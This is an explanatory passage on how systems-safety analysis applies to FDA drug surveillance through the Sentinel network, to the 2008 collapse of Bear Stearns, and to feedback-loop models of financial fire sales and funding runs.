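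A Sentinel Initiative (2024) poster lists 13 data partners. By April 2024 their records covered 1.3 billion person-years and 128.7 million people still enrolled and adding new data. David Graham's study of Vioxx, which used one health provider's records, took nearly three years. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *Drug Studies*, Sentinel can often complete a safety analysis in months because the data and programs are ready in advance.

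### Why reports can miss a heart attack

An imaginary painkiller raises the risk of heart attack by 30 per cent. Each month 10,000 insured people start taking it, and all of them continue. Without the drug, 10 in every 1,000 of them would have a heart attack in a year.

After six months, 60,000 people have started the drug and taken it for a combined 17,500 years. They would have had 175 heart attacks anyway, and the drug raises the number to about 228. A doctor treating one of these heart attacks cannot tell whether the drug caused it. If doctors report one heart attack in 100, the FDA receives about two reports, as it would for a harmless drug.

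After two years there have been 3,250 heart attacks instead of 2,500, and the FDA has about 33 reports instead of 25. It still cannot detect the increase, because it does not know how many people took the drug or what share of heart attacks doctors report. Even if it did, the number of reports could easily differ from 25 by five or more through chance.

A record search counts heart attacks whether or not anyone suspects the drug. Suppose it compares the drug's users with an equally large group of similar people on an older painkiller, and after six months finds about 228 heart attacks among the users and 175 in the other group. Chance would typically produce a gap of about √(228 + 175), or 20, so a gap of 53 is strong grounds for concern. The FDA would learn of the gap somewhat after six months, because claims take time to arrive and analysts need time to design the study, but probably still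 more than a year sooner than it could from reports alone. In the prescribing model of Leveson's group, this shorter delay strengthens the balancing loop.

The search depends on a sound comparison between the two groups. One Sentinel study compared people on proton pump inhibitors, a common type of heartburn drug, with people on famotidine, another heartburn drug. The first analysis found a 55 per cent higher risk of hospitalisation for COVID-19 among commercially insured patients, but a 17 per cent lower risk among Medicare patients. When analysts adjusted for more differences between the patients and extended the study period, they found no significant increase in either insurance group. The FDA attributed the original results to inadequate adjustment.

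Errors of that size could hide the effect of the imaginary painkiller or be mistaken for it. They would also have made it harder to find the harm from Vioxx, because insurance claims do not show which patients bought aspirin without a prescription.

### What Sentinel has found

*Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting between FDA and drug companies, reports the agency's count of 784 Sentinel analyses completed since 2016. The analyses had contributed to 12 label changes, four public safety warnings or notices, one withdrawal and the removal of two risk programmes. One safety question can require several analyses, so these figures do not give a success rate.

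Sentinel often shows that a suspected harm is absent or too small to justify action. The FDA ran 86 studies between 2022 and 2024 and concluded in 17 of them that no action was needed. These findings are useful because a false alarm can keep patients from a drug that would help them.

In 2023, for example, the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour among people taking GLP-1 receptor agonists, a new class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs. It used Sentinel to compare patients with type 2 diabetes on these drugs with similar patients on two other types of diabetes drug. There were 1.13 cases of intentional self-harm per 1,000 person-years on GLP-1 drugs, against 1.22 and 1.37 on the others. In January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from three weight-loss products. The main Sentinel comparison left out people without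 diabetes who take the drugs to lose weight, but the FDA also drew on clinical trials and other studies.

In another case, a single published report described dangerously low blood sugar in an infant taking a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug. The FDA used Sentinel to find out how often children took these drugs and how often their blood sugar fell too low. It then combined the results with other evidence and changed the labels for the whole class.

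In both cases someone had already suspected the drug. Sentinel can also search thousands of health outcomes at once for harms that nobody suspects, and the FDA made this routine after three trial runs in 2022. By December 2025 Sentinel had run such searches for eight products. Two of the searches produced alerts that the FDA investigated formally, according to the Sentinel Operations Center, but the agency closed both before a full evaluation.

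*Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real-World Evidence to Inform Decision-Making Throughout Pharmacovigilance Signal Management* cites a review of more than 2,400 drug safety signals from 1986 to 2019. Only 2.9 per cent rested on studies of groups of patients, and most of those studies were checking suspicions raised elsewhere. In a British trial of general searching in primary care records, reviewers dismissed more than 400 of about 500 statistical alerts at the first check. Health records have so far been better for testing suspicions than for raising them, and each false alert takes up staff time.

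### When the FDA needs a new study

The law lets the FDA require a company to study a safety concern only if reports and Sentinel are insufficient to assess it. Slides from a Sentinel Initiative (2024) workshop show that the agency found Sentinel insufficient for 197 of 330 concerns between 2016 and 2021, and for another 134 from 2022 to 2024. Of those 134, 125 arose before approval.

The Sentinel Operations Center lists the reasons for the later cases, except those that involved searching for unexpected harm in pregnancy. In 60 cases, the claims lacked clinical details such as laboratory results. In 43, the billing codes could not identify the condition reliably. In 25, the records did not follow patients for long enough, usually because the concern was cancer, which can take years to develop.

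The FDA has tried to fill the first gap with a second network that links claims to medical records and covers more than 25 million people. Claims alone had not been good enough to determine whether certain diabetes drugs cause acute pancreatitis. Analysts used the linked records to study the question and found an increase in risk unlikely. But the network covers far fewer people than the main database, so it is less suitable for studying rare harms.

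By the end of 2024, the FDA had decided to use Sentinel instead of requiring a company study for 26 serious risks of 11 drugs, and it had finished assessing 16 of those risks. For other concerns, it needs the power to require company studies, which Congress gave it in 2007. That power addresses one of the main gaps in the Vioxx case, where Merck never ran a trial designed to measure heart attacks. But it protects patients only if the company finishes the study and the FDA acts on the result.

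### Easing the risk programmes

The FDA's risk programmes, known as REMS, add conditions to the use of a drug, such as training for doctors or regular blood tests. The FDA has recently used Sentinel to help decide which of these programmes to end.

Clozapine treats schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but it can cause a dangerous shortage of white blood cells. From 2015 its risk programme required regular blood tests and proof that they were done. The FDA began reviewing the programme in 2023 and used Sentinel to study how many patients had the tests and how many developed the shortage. In November 2024 its advisers voted 14 to 1 that the paperwork was not necessary for safe use. The FDA ended the programme in June 2025 and expected more patients to be able to get the drug. The change relates to another hazard in the group's Vioxx analysis, that patients do not get a treatment they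 need.

The FDA relaxed its restrictions on the bowel drug alosetron more gradually. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2000 after some patients developed ischaemic colitis (bowel damage from poor blood flow), and the FDA let it return in 2002 with restrictions. In 2016 the agency made training for doctors optional and stopped requiring a special sticker on prescriptions. Sentinel data then showed that the rate of colitis from 2016 to 2020 was consistent with the rate on the label, and the FDA ended the remaining requirements.

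The transplant drug mycophenolate can harm a fetus. Sentinel data showed that women had taken it during only 604 of about 7.4 million pregnancies, which helped persuade the FDA that the drug no longer needed a risk programme.

A low rate of harm can mean that a programme is unnecessary or that it is working. Ontario's government had the same difficulty when years with few problems seemed to justify further cuts in water monitoring. Of the FDA's three decisions to drop requirements, the one on alosetron has the best evidence, because the agency loosened the rules first and then measured what happened. For mycophenolate, the programme itself might partly explain the low figure. The FDA could test all three decisions by repeating the Sentinel analyses now that the requirements are gone.

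### Inside a drug company

Drug companies also look for new side effects and decide when to propose a label change. Adesina, Hochberg and colleagues (2016), in *System Theoretic Process Analysis of a Pharmacovigilance Signal Management Process*, applied STPA to this work at Roche. They treated it as a control loop meant to keep the label accurate, with reports of harm as the feedback and label changes as the control action. Their diagram had 28 controllers, 45 control actions and 56 feedback channels.

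As with drug approval, errors in either direction are hazardous. A label that omits a real side effect exposes patients to harm, while one that lists a false side effect may put them off a useful drug or lead a doctor to blame the drug and overlook the real cause of a symptom.

One unsafe control action the analysts considered was a safety team leader failing to request a report evaluating a new signal. This could happen if, for example, a colleague never passed on the signal, either because they had misread the plan for routine searches or because they gave too little weight to the best evidence when sources conflicted.

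*Assessing the value of system theoretic process analysis in a pharmacovigilance process* (Adesina, Hussain and colleagues, 2017), the published version, identified 215 scenarios that could lead to a loss. Existing safeguards covered 91, and current or planned measurements related to another 28. The analysts set aside 25 as implausible, inconsequential, undetectable or outside the study. They grouped the remaining 71 into 26 recommendations. One was to examine the signals that outsiders had spotted first, in case Roche's own statistical thresholds were too high. Another was to train safety scientists to question their managers on medical matters.

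The study took several person-months, and it did not measure whether the recommendations led to better labels. It is also less informative about a dispute like the one over Vioxx. The analysts could not assess medical judgement directly, so they assumed that a second reviewer makes a mistake less likely and looked for ways the review might fail. They included conflicts of interest, but a second reviewer helps little if both reviewers work for a company that wants to believe its drug is safe. At Merck, the heart attacks in VIGOR were known, and the dispute was over what they meant.

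### Checking the predictions

The best evidence on whether the FDA now acts sooner comes from *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, published in February 2026 by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues. They followed 560 new drugs approved between 2001 and 2019 until the end of 2024, and recorded when the FDA first took any of three actions, namely a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind) or a public safety communication. Only 1.4 per cent of the drugs were withdrawn, according to AJMC.

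| | Approved before the law took effect | Approved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 164 | 396 |
| Drugs with a safety action within five years | 34 (20.7 per cent) | 57 (14.4 per cent) |
| Median time to that action | 3.1 years | 1.8 years |

The median covers only drugs that had an action within five years. When Doernberg and colleagues included all the drugs and adjusted for differences between them, the time to a first action was about 60 per cent shorter after the law. Given the statistical uncertainty, however, the true change could have been anything from 85 per cent shorter to 7 per cent longer. The study therefore does not show that the law had an effect, but it does not rule out a large one.

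The prediction that better data would bring earlier warnings has partly held. Early actions came sooner, but better data may not be the reason. The FDA counts its Sentinel analyses only from 2016, so Sentinel could have done little for the first drugs approved under the new law. The FDA also acted sooner on drugs approved through some of its faster routes, which might have affected the comparison.

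The study is a weaker test of the prediction that the power to order label changes and require studies would speed up the FDA, because it left out ordinary label changes, the agency's usual response to a FAERS signal. The 2002 change to the Vioxx label, for example, would not have counted, because it put the heart risk under "precautions" rather than in a boxed warning. Counting the FDA's label orders would not settle the question either, because a company may agree to a change sooner if it knows the agency can order one. Drugs with a required study at approval did have their first safety action sooner, perhaps because the studies exposed the harm or because the FDA required them for drugs it was already worried about.

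Sentinel could help test the prediction that marketing would influence doctors less. The FDA is using it to track prescriptions of hydrochlorothiazide, a blood pressure drug, after a label update. A fall in prescriptions would show that doctors respond to the new information, but not that marketing had become less influential. An earlier Sentinel study suggests that safety advice does not always reach doctors. It found that 9.4 per cent of COVID-19 patients outside hospital received steroids within 14 days of diagnosis, despite recommendations against using them for mild cases. Among Medicare patients the figure was 16.4 per cent.

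The group also expected the FDA's new duties to be more than its staff could handle. The Yale figures are consistent with this, since about 190 of the 603 signals were still open at least two years after the last of the 603 appeared. Some of them may have been waiting for evidence, though, rather than for someone to examine it. The FDA notes that in 2016 Congress replaced the 2007 law's requirement for "bi-weekly screening" of reports with one for "screenings". This gave the agency more freedom and may be another sign of strain, but it does not show that the agency was checking less often.

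The prediction that the surveillance office would usually lose disagreements with the Office of New Drugs remains open, because these evaluations count the FDA's actions but do not record which office wanted them. They also do not cover the prediction that stricter conflict-of-interest rules would make advisers harder to find. Testing that requires figures on vacancies and refusals.

### New databases and the next round of fees

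In March 2026 the FDA replaced FAERS with the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which also covers vaccines, medical devices and other products. AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters* (2026) gives the cost of the seven old databases as about $37 million a year and the expected saving as $120 million over five years. The agency had already begun publishing FAERS data daily, according to RT Magazine's *FDA Begins Real-Time Reporting of Adverse Event Data*. Outsiders can therefore examine new reports much sooner. But the reports still do not show how many people took each drug, so a faster version of FAERS would be little better at detecting the imaginary painkiller's heart attacks.

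Citeline's *FDA Aims To Tap Sentinel Data Network For Drug Effectiveness Studies* reports that the White House requested $6.8 billion for the FDA for 2026, 3.9 per cent less than its funding at the time. Meanwhile, the FDA wants to fund ten employees to run Sentinel analyses instead of leaving them to contractors. That is a small staff for a system of Sentinel's size, but it would give the FDA more of the in-house experience that NASA lost through contracting.

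Drug companies' fees help pay for Sentinel, and the current fee agreement expires at the end of September 2027. At a meeting in December 2025, the FDA asked industry representatives to continue the system's annual operating funds. It did not ask to renew $16.25 million for two sets of research projects that it expected to complete. The representatives, who included people from Johnson & Johnson and Amgen, asked about companies' access to the data and whether the funding plan was sustainable.

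This partly supports the prediction that safety fees would make the surveillance office dependent on the industry. The office that runs Sentinel monitors these companies' drugs, and the FDA has to justify the system's budget to them. The minutes do not show that this has weakened any safety decision.

The companies' interests are also more complicated than in the group's model. Company representatives said they expected Sentinel to replace more of the studies that the FDA requires when it approves a drug. Because Sentinel can save companies the cost of a study, they have a reason to support it, but also a reason to press the FDA to rely on it when the data are not good enough. If the FDA starts to find Sentinel sufficient much more often, a comparison with the reasons it gave for earlier refusals would show whether the data had improved or the FDA had lowered its standard.

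## The fall of Bear Stearns treated as an engineering accident, 2008 to 2012

Unlike a shuttle, a town's water supply or a painkiller, a bank cannot physically injure anyone, which makes it a harder case for a method that began with spacecraft and chemical plants. *Engineering Financial Safety* (Spencer, 2012) applied CAST to the investment bank Bear Stearns, which needed a government-backed rescue in March 2008. Melissa Spencer wrote it as a thesis at MIT under Leveson, after four years as a technology consultant in finance. She chose Bear Stearns partly because its executives had told an official inquiry that the collapse was like "an act of God". She thought this was a poor excuse, because people had designed the financial system and ran it.

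### Borrowing by the day

An investment bank helps companies sell shares and bonds, and also trades on its own account. Commercial banks fund many of their assets with customers' deposits, but investment banks have no such deposits and must borrow elsewhere. Timothy Geithner, who then ran the New York branch of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, told the Senate in *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures* (2008) that investment banks financed large parts of their business with very short-term loans in the repo market.

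In a repo, a bank sells a security and agrees to buy it back, usually the next day. In Spencer's example, the lender pays $98 for a security worth $100. The $2 difference, known as the haircut, protects the lender if the bank fails to buy the security back. The bank then has to borrow again. According to *March 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, one Federal Reserve official compared this to a home loan that the owner must refinance every week.

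Nervous lenders can ask for a larger haircut. Suppose a bank finances $50 billion of securities in this way. If the haircut rises from 2 to 10 per cent, the bank must find another $4 billion by the next day. If the lenders stop lending, it must find $49 billion.

Bear Stearns had also borrowed heavily. Its assets were about 33 times its shareholders' equity, according to *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), a report by the Inspector General of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the bank's main regulator. At that ratio, known as leverage, a fall of about 3 per cent in the value of the assets would wipe out the equity. Outsiders saw a lower ratio, because Bear Stearns sold assets at the end of each quarter and bought them back at the start of the next.

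### Eight months and four days

Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five big American investment banks, and it specialised in securities backed by home loans. In July 2007 two hedge funds it managed went bankrupt after losing money on risky mortgages. Three days later the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave the bank a negative outlook. In October two large lenders reduced their exposure to the bank: Federated Investors stopped making it unsecured loans, and State Street limited its repo lending to overnight loans. Bear Stearns replaced much of its unsecured borrowing with repos. It ended the year with its first quarterly loss, which the Los Angeles Times' *Wall Street giant gets Fed bailout* put at $854 million.

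The SEC's *Chairman Cox Letter to Basel Committee in Support of New Guidance* (2008) gives the bank's daily liquidity, meaning its cash and the assets it could easily sell. The events in the table come mainly from Spencer's timeline.

| March 2008 | Liquidity | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10 | $18.1 billion | Moody's downgraded 15 mortgage securities that Bear Stearns had issued, and rumours spread |
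| Tuesday 11 | $11.5 billion | The Federal Reserve announced loans for investment banks, to start later that month; Goldman Sachs refused a $5 million trade that would have exposed it to Bear Stearns |
| Wednesday 12 | $12.4 billion | Goldman accepted the trade, but the news was out; Bear Stearns paid $1.1 billion to trading partners who wanted more security |
| Thursday 13 | $2 billion | Bear Stearns told the SEC that it could not operate normally the next day |

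The New York Fed then lent Bear Stearns $12.9 billion through the commercial bank JPMorgan Chase, because investment banks could not normally borrow from the Federal Reserve. Spencer dates the loan to Thursday, but Geithner's testimony shows that officials agreed on it early on Friday. On Sunday JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns for $2 a share, and the Fed financed the removal of some of Bear Stearns's mortgage assets. Eight days later JPMorgan raised the price to $10.

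### A heater that cuts out in the cold

CAST needs a process that somebody is trying to control. Spencer used the bank's balance sheet, and took as its governing law the accounting equation

assets = liabilities + equity.

She then drew a control loop around it. An actuator is the part of a loop that carries out the controller's commands, such as the heater that a thermostat switches on. In Spencer's loop, Bear Stearns is the controller and the market is both sensor and actuator. The market is the sensor because prices and lenders' terms show the bank how healthy its balance sheet is, and the actuator because the bank's traders can change the balance sheet only if someone in the market agrees to buy, sell or lend.

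The combination is dangerous because a bank in trouble needs people to lend to it or buy its assets, and those people become less willing to do so when they notice the trouble. Spencer adds that, unlike a dam, a healthy bank can be destroyed by rumours if enough people believe them and start a run. As a bank finds it harder to borrow, it must sell assets, which lowers their price and makes the bank look weaker still. Other researchers have since modelled this reinforcing loop mathematically.

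Lenders did not stop lending at the first sign of trouble, though. Since the autumn of 2007 they had been shortening their loans and asking for more collateral. By March 2008, the interest rate on one of Bear Stearns's ten-year bonds had risen from 3.62 to 4.6 percentage points above the rate on government debt. For months, therefore, the sensor was showing trouble while the actuator still worked, if less well each month. The bank used that time to cut its mortgage holdings, but the Inspector General found that it raised no new equity in 2007 or 2008.

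### The four hazards

Spencer identified four hazards and turned each into a safety constraint.

| Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The bank cannot pay its debts, because it cannot sell its assets quickly enough | It must be able to pay debts as they fall due |
| The bank owes more than it owns | Its balance sheet must always be solvent |
| The market cannot work out what a security is worth | Traders must have enough information to value it |
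| The market cannot tell whether a bank is creditworthy | There must be a clear and unbiased source of information about the bank's health |

Spencer wanted constraints that still let a bank take risks. Requiring a bank to be able to repay everyone at all times would prevent runs but also stop it making a profit, because banks earn money by holding assets they cannot immediately turn into cash. Like the drug regulator, a bank regulator has no option without drawbacks.

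The first two hazards are easy to confuse, and officials disagreed about which of them had occurred. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, maintained that Bear Stearns had enough capital throughout and fell because people lost confidence in it. The Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the firm had both a liquidity problem and a capital problem. Spencer's equation cannot resolve the disagreement, because every balance sheet satisfies it. She treats it as a test of solvency, but an insolvent bank also satisfies it, with negative equity. Her four hazards already serve the purpose she gives the equation.

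The fourth hazard certainly arose. On 14 March the SEC said that Bear Stearns had held more than $17 billion of liquid assets on 11 March, but Cox's letter of 20 March shows that the pool fell to $11.5 billion on the 11th. In May the agency announced that it would require investment banks to publish their capital and liquidity, according to The Washington Times (2008). Such figures can stop a false rumour, but if the market is both sensor and actuator, an accurate report of a sudden fall would speed up a run.

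### What Spencer found about the regulators

The SEC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury all had some responsibility for Bear Stearns or its markets, under different laws. Spencer could not identify a single body at the top of the control structure, and considered this a flaw in itself. She also says it was unclear who regulated many of the bank's subsidiaries. She overstates this gap, since her own history of the rules explains that the SEC began monitoring investment banks' subsidiaries under a voluntary programme in 2004.

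She thought the regulators had a wrong process model. They believed that firms would police themselves to stay competitive, that the failure of a lightly regulated firm would hurt only its investors, and that no single failure could endanger the whole system. Harvard Magazine's *A risk-management plan to help prevent financial crises* (2009) likewise blames a philosophy, influential for three decades, that firms without government insurance could largely be trusted to manage their own risks. It counts Bear Stearns among the least regulated parts of the system.

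The regulators also relied on credit ratings from agencies paid by the firms they rated. Spencer lists the regulators' failure to secure an unbiased source of ratings among their unsafe control actions. The evidence from Bear Stearns's own rating is mixed, because Standard & Poor's lowered its outlook on the firm seven months before the collapse, so at least one agency was willing to displease a customer.

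Most American rules aimed to keep each bank healthy, on the assumption that healthy banks would make a healthy system. Spencer compares this to the belief that a machine is safe if all its parts are reliable. In Spencer's example, every bank must be able to repay half of what it owes within a day. Bank A takes in $100, keeps $50 and lends $50 to bank B. Bank B keeps $25 and lends $25 to bank C. Each obeys the rule. But if C fails to repay, B has only $25 to repay the $50 it owes A, and A then has only $75 to repay the $100 it took in.

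### The SEC's programme for investment banks

Spencer chose to study how regulators made rules rather than how they supervised particular banks, which the SEC's own auditor examined. Under its 2004 programme, the SEC oversaw five investment banks as whole groups, including affiliates that nobody else regulated. Bear Stearns joined in 2005. Banks volunteered because the programme let their trading subsidiaries calculate the capital they needed with a more favourable method based on mathematical models, and because the European Union would otherwise have restricted their business there. The programme had about 25 staff, and a team of three monitored each bank.

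Bear Stearns met the programme's requirements until it collapsed. Its capital was well above the minimum of 10 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Its liquidity pool was supposed to last a year without unsecured borrowing, and the SEC had set a floor of $5 billion. The pool grew from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion on 6 March 2008, a week before the firm collapsed. The shorter loans and rising bond rate gave earlier warning than the pool, which was a lagging indicator.

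The liquidity test assumed that lenders would always accept good collateral, even if they charged more. By 13 March some would not lend to Bear Stearns even against US government bonds. The assumption also let a bank improve its result by replacing unsecured loans with repos, as Bear Stearns did, even though this left it more exposed to a run by repo lenders.

From November 2006, the bank's own planners used a 60-day forecast that did not assume repo lending would continue, and they tried to arrange committed loans in advance. This complicates Spencer's finding that Bear Stearns wrongly believed lenders would keep accepting its assets, because some of its staff had at least planned for the possibility that they would not. But its former treasurer, Robert Upton, told the inquiry commission that before that week he had never worried about repo lending disappearing.

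The SEC's Office of Inspector General found that SEC staff had also seen several warning signs. They knew that the bank's mortgage holdings had exceeded its own limits, that its leverage was high, and that its risk managers were too few, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and worked close to the traders they were meant to check. The staff did not make the bank reduce its mortgage holdings or its leverage, and the Inspector General's outside expert found no sign that they had pressed it to raise equity before March 2008. In STAMP's terms, the SEC was receiving feedback but failing to use the control actions it had, though Spencer does not make this point.

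Officials disagreed about whether the SEC had the powers it needed. Michael Halloran, an adviser to Cox, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the SEC had ample authority to make Bear Stearns cut its leverage and sell mortgage securities. He recalled asking the official in charge of the programme why the SEC had not done so, and being told that its job was to protect customers' assets, not to tell banks how to run their business. When the SEC ended the programme in September 2008, Cox blamed its design, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work" because banks could leave whenever they liked. Their freedom to leave may have made the staff timid, but it does not explain why the staff's test left out a run by repo lenders.

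The programme also set no limit on leverage. The old rules had limited the ratio of debt to net capital to below 15 to 1, but only for the banks' trading subsidiaries, which could choose a different capital test. Dropping the limit may therefore have mattered less than a comparison of 15 with 33 would imply. The auditor also cautioned that it had not tried to establish what caused the collapse.

In the final week, the SEC was following the bank's finances daily but could not lend it money. The Federal Reserve could lend but had never examined the bank, and the New York Fed sent in its examiners only on the night of 13 March. The feedback and the control action therefore belonged to different controllers. That July, the two agencies signed an agreement to share information. Spencer drew all the regulators as a single controller, so her control loop does not show the split between them, and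 she discusses overlapping jurisdiction only in general terms.

### Two explanations of one collapse

The ten-member inquiry commission appointed by Congress published its report in 2011. Spencer treated the report's chapter on Bear Stearns as the closest thing to an official accident report and compared her own results with it.

| | Inquiry commission | Spencer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate causes | Risky mortgage assets, short-term borrowing, high leverage and runs by lenders and clients | A distressed market could no longer buy or lend; the bank had no plan for a sudden change and had spread its risks only within one market |
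| Underlying causes | Weak corporate governance and risk management | Neither the bank nor its regulators understood its place in the wider system |
| Regulation | The SEC did not restrict risky activities, and allowed too much leverage and too little liquidity | Complicated, divided rules; attention to single firms; no unbiased ratings; no emergency protection against a run |
| Pay | Bonuses based on return on equity encouraged leverage and short-term gains | Traders gained quickly from profits, while losses affected them only slowly and indirectly |

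Spencer objected that the commission's account read like a novel, looked for villains and judged decisions with hindsight. For example, it reported that Bear Stearns paid out 58 per cent of its 2007 revenue to staff despite its losses, without explaining how such pay came about. Her own explanation, based on her diagram, is that a trader who makes money can claim the credit at once, while disapproval of a loss has to pass from shareholders to the board, the chief executive and the business unit before it reaches the trader.

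The commission's evidence weakens that argument in the case of senior staff, who received about half of each bonus in shares they had to hold for five years. Yet Spencer also cites research that found top executives of the failing investment banks made large net gains over 2000 to 2008, despite their losses in the crisis. Pay may have encouraged risk, but neither account shows how much.

She made five recommendations:

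1. Simplify financial regulation and create a single oversight body.
2. Have that body study how the system's complexity creates risk, and adapt its rules as the system changes.
3. Make financial firms analyse their own safety control structures regularly.
4. Make sure that losses affect pay as much as gains do, or else limit pay across the industry.
5. Regulate the mix of short-term and long-term borrowing, and require a plan for the failure of any source of funds.

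The fifth recommendation follows most directly from her analysis and from the run. But Bear Stearns already had a contingency funding plan, so requiring one would help only if a regulator tested its assumptions. The first recommendation has weaker support. A single regulator would have had both the SEC's information and the Federal Reserve's money, but it might have made the same mistake about repos. Congress had also chosen a council of existing regulators instead two years earlier. Spencer argues that a government guarantee like those that protect commercial banks might have kept Bear Stearns from the brink, but she doesn't include one in her recommendations. A guarantee would act as a second actuator that still works when the market does not, though bankers who expect a rescue may take more risks.

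### How far the thesis can be trusted

Spencer says that almost every point she makes about Bear Stearns had been made before, but she claims that CAST reaches these findings more objectively. The commission struggled to agree, and its report includes 126 pages of dissent, according to FDLP's *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), a notice from the US government's library programme. But CAST also leaves a good deal to the analyst's judgement. Spencer chose to accept greed and risk as fixed features of finance, to study rules rather than supervision, and to place the market outside the bank. Another analyst could have chosen differently and blamed different controllers.

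She worked from public sources and acknowledges that her knowledge of the bank came from the media. She merged its departments into one controller and its regulators into another because she thought separating them would mean guessing. For the regulators this was too cautious, because by 2012 the SEC auditor's report, Geithner's testimony and the commission's interviews were public, and they show what each agency knew and could do in the final week. The thesis also contains mistakes that an insider would probably have caught. For example, it describes a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), which is a security backed by a pool of debts, as an insurance contract against a company's default, which is a credit default swap.

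Spencer invited people with inside knowledge to redo the analysis. She also took up a proposal by Fielding, Lo and Yang for an agency that would investigate financial disasters as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, and suggested that it could use CAST. Such an agency could demand records and question staff, so it could model the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the bank's own risk managers as separate controllers.

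## Feedback models of the financial crisis, 2011 to 2016

Spencer drew Bear Stearns and its market as a single loop, but she had no way to work out whether a disturbance would die away or grow. Chemical engineers face this problem with reactors, which may settle down after a disturbance or explode. In *Process Systems Engineering as a Modeling Paradigm for Analyzing Systemic Risk* (2015), Bookstaber, Glasserman and colleagues applied one of the engineers' methods to a bank. Richard Bookstaber worked at the Office of Financial Research, a unit of the US Treasury, and his co-author Venkat Venkatasubramanian, an engineer at Columbia University, had used the method on chemical plants since the 1990s. Bookstaber and colleagues argued that financial firms had designed safeguards for themselves, but nobody had designed the whole system to be safe.

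### From a reactor to a bank

The method uses a signed directed graph. Each node is a quantity, such as a temperature or a price, and each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. A plus sign on an arrow means the two quantities move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions.

Bookstaber and colleagues introduce the idea with a tank in which a chemical reaction gives off heat. A faster reaction raises the temperature, and a higher temperature speeds up the reaction. Both arrows in this loop are positive, so the reaction can run away unless coolant removes the heat. A faster reaction also uses up the raw material, which slows the reaction, so that loop has one negative arrow. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of negative arrows and balancing if it has an odd number.

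The bank in their model is a bank-dealer, which lends to clients and also trades securities with them. It has three parts:

- The finance desk borrows cash from money market funds and other lenders, using securities as collateral.
- The prime broker lends some of that cash to a hedge fund.
- The trading desk buys securities that clients want to sell and holds them until it finds a buyer.

In this simplified model, everyone holds the same security, so its price affects them all. Lenders lend in proportion to the value of the collateral. The hedge fund and the trading desk each try to keep their leverage (assets divided by capital) at a target.

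A computer can list every loop in such a graph by following the arrows from each node until the path returns to its start or reaches a dead end. *Modeling and Analyzing Systemic Risk in Complex Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, 2018), a thesis by one of the paper's authors, lists 14 loops in the graph of the bank-dealer. Twelve are reinforcing, and the other two are the leverage controls of the hedge fund and the trading desk.

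The hedge fund's sensible rule for controlling its leverage can become dangerous. When its leverage is too high, the fund sells shares and repays part of its loan, which lowers its leverage. Taken alone, this is a balancing loop. But the sale also lowers the share price, which raises the fund's leverage. Including this effect adds a second minus sign to the loop and makes it reinforcing. When prices rise, a fund that keeps to a leverage target borrows and buys more.

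### A fire sale in numbers

This example starts from figures Bookstaber and colleagues invented to demonstrate the arithmetic. A hedge fund owns 500 million shares at $10 each, worth $5 billion. It borrowed $4 billion and put in $1 billion of its own, so its leverage is 5. The price then falls by 1 per cent, to $9.90.

1. The shares are now worth $4.95 billion. The fund still owes $4 billion, so its capital has shrunk to $950 million and its leverage has risen to 5.2.
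2. At a leverage of 5, capital of $950 million supports only $4.75 billion of shares. The fund sells $200 million of shares and uses the money to repay part of its loan.
3. The trading desk buys these shares with borrowed money. It already had $15 billion of shares and $1 billion of capital, so the purchase raises its leverage by about 1.3 per cent.
4. The desk sells shares to get back to its own target, and the price falls again. Bookstaber and colleagues assume that each 1 per cent rise in the desk's leverage lowers the price by 0.1 per cent in a normal market and by 2 per cent in a crisis.

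| | Normal market | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| First price fall | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Fund's first sale | $200 million | $200 million |
| Second price fall | 0.13 per cent | 2.7 per cent |
| Fund's second sale | $25 million | $507 million |

The fund and the desk follow the same rules in the normal market and in the crisis. In the normal market each round is smaller than the one before and the disturbance dies away, but in the crisis each round is larger.

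The paper's figures for the second price fall are about four times as large, at 0.53 and 10.53 per cent. It treats a 5 per cent cut in the fund's loan as a 5 per cent cut in the fund's shares and a 5 per cent rise in the desk's. But the desk holds three times as many shares as the fund. Counting the shares makes the second fall smaller, but the loop still dies away in a normal market and grows in a crisis.

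The example leaves out the trading desk's loss on its own shares, which the paper treats as a separate loop. In Zhang's results, this loop is the most violent. A 1 per cent fall in the price costs the desk $150 million of its $1 billion of capital, and the price then falls by another 1.65 per cent even in a normal market. For a first fall of 5 per cent in a crisis, the calculation gives a second fall of 560 per cent, which is impossible. The invented figures therefore cannot show how large a real fire sale would be. Bookstaber and colleagues say that in practice analysts could estimate the strength of each arrow from market data and the judgement of experienced traders.

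### The funding run

A funding run starts with the bank's lenders instead of its clients. Lenders may doubt the quality of the collateral, see its price fall, or lose confidence and demand more of it. The finance desk then has less cash to pass on. The prime broker lends less to the hedge fund, which has to sell shares, and the trading desk sells some too because it can no longer afford to hold as many. These sales lower the price, so the lenders' collateral is worth less and the lenders cut their lending again. The run on Bear Stearns's repo funding had the same structure.

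Each of these two events can cause the other. When a hedge fund's sales push the price down far enough, lenders' collateral loses value and they lend less. When a funding run makes the trading desk sell, the falling price can force the hedge fund to sell as well.

Zhang's results understate the danger of a funding run because a loop counts as unsafe only if a single pass lowers the price by 10 per cent or more. A funding-run loop that turns a 1 per cent fall into a 2 per cent fall during a crisis therefore counts as safe, although at that rate the next falls would be 4, 8 and 16 per cent. A better test is whether each fall is larger than the last.

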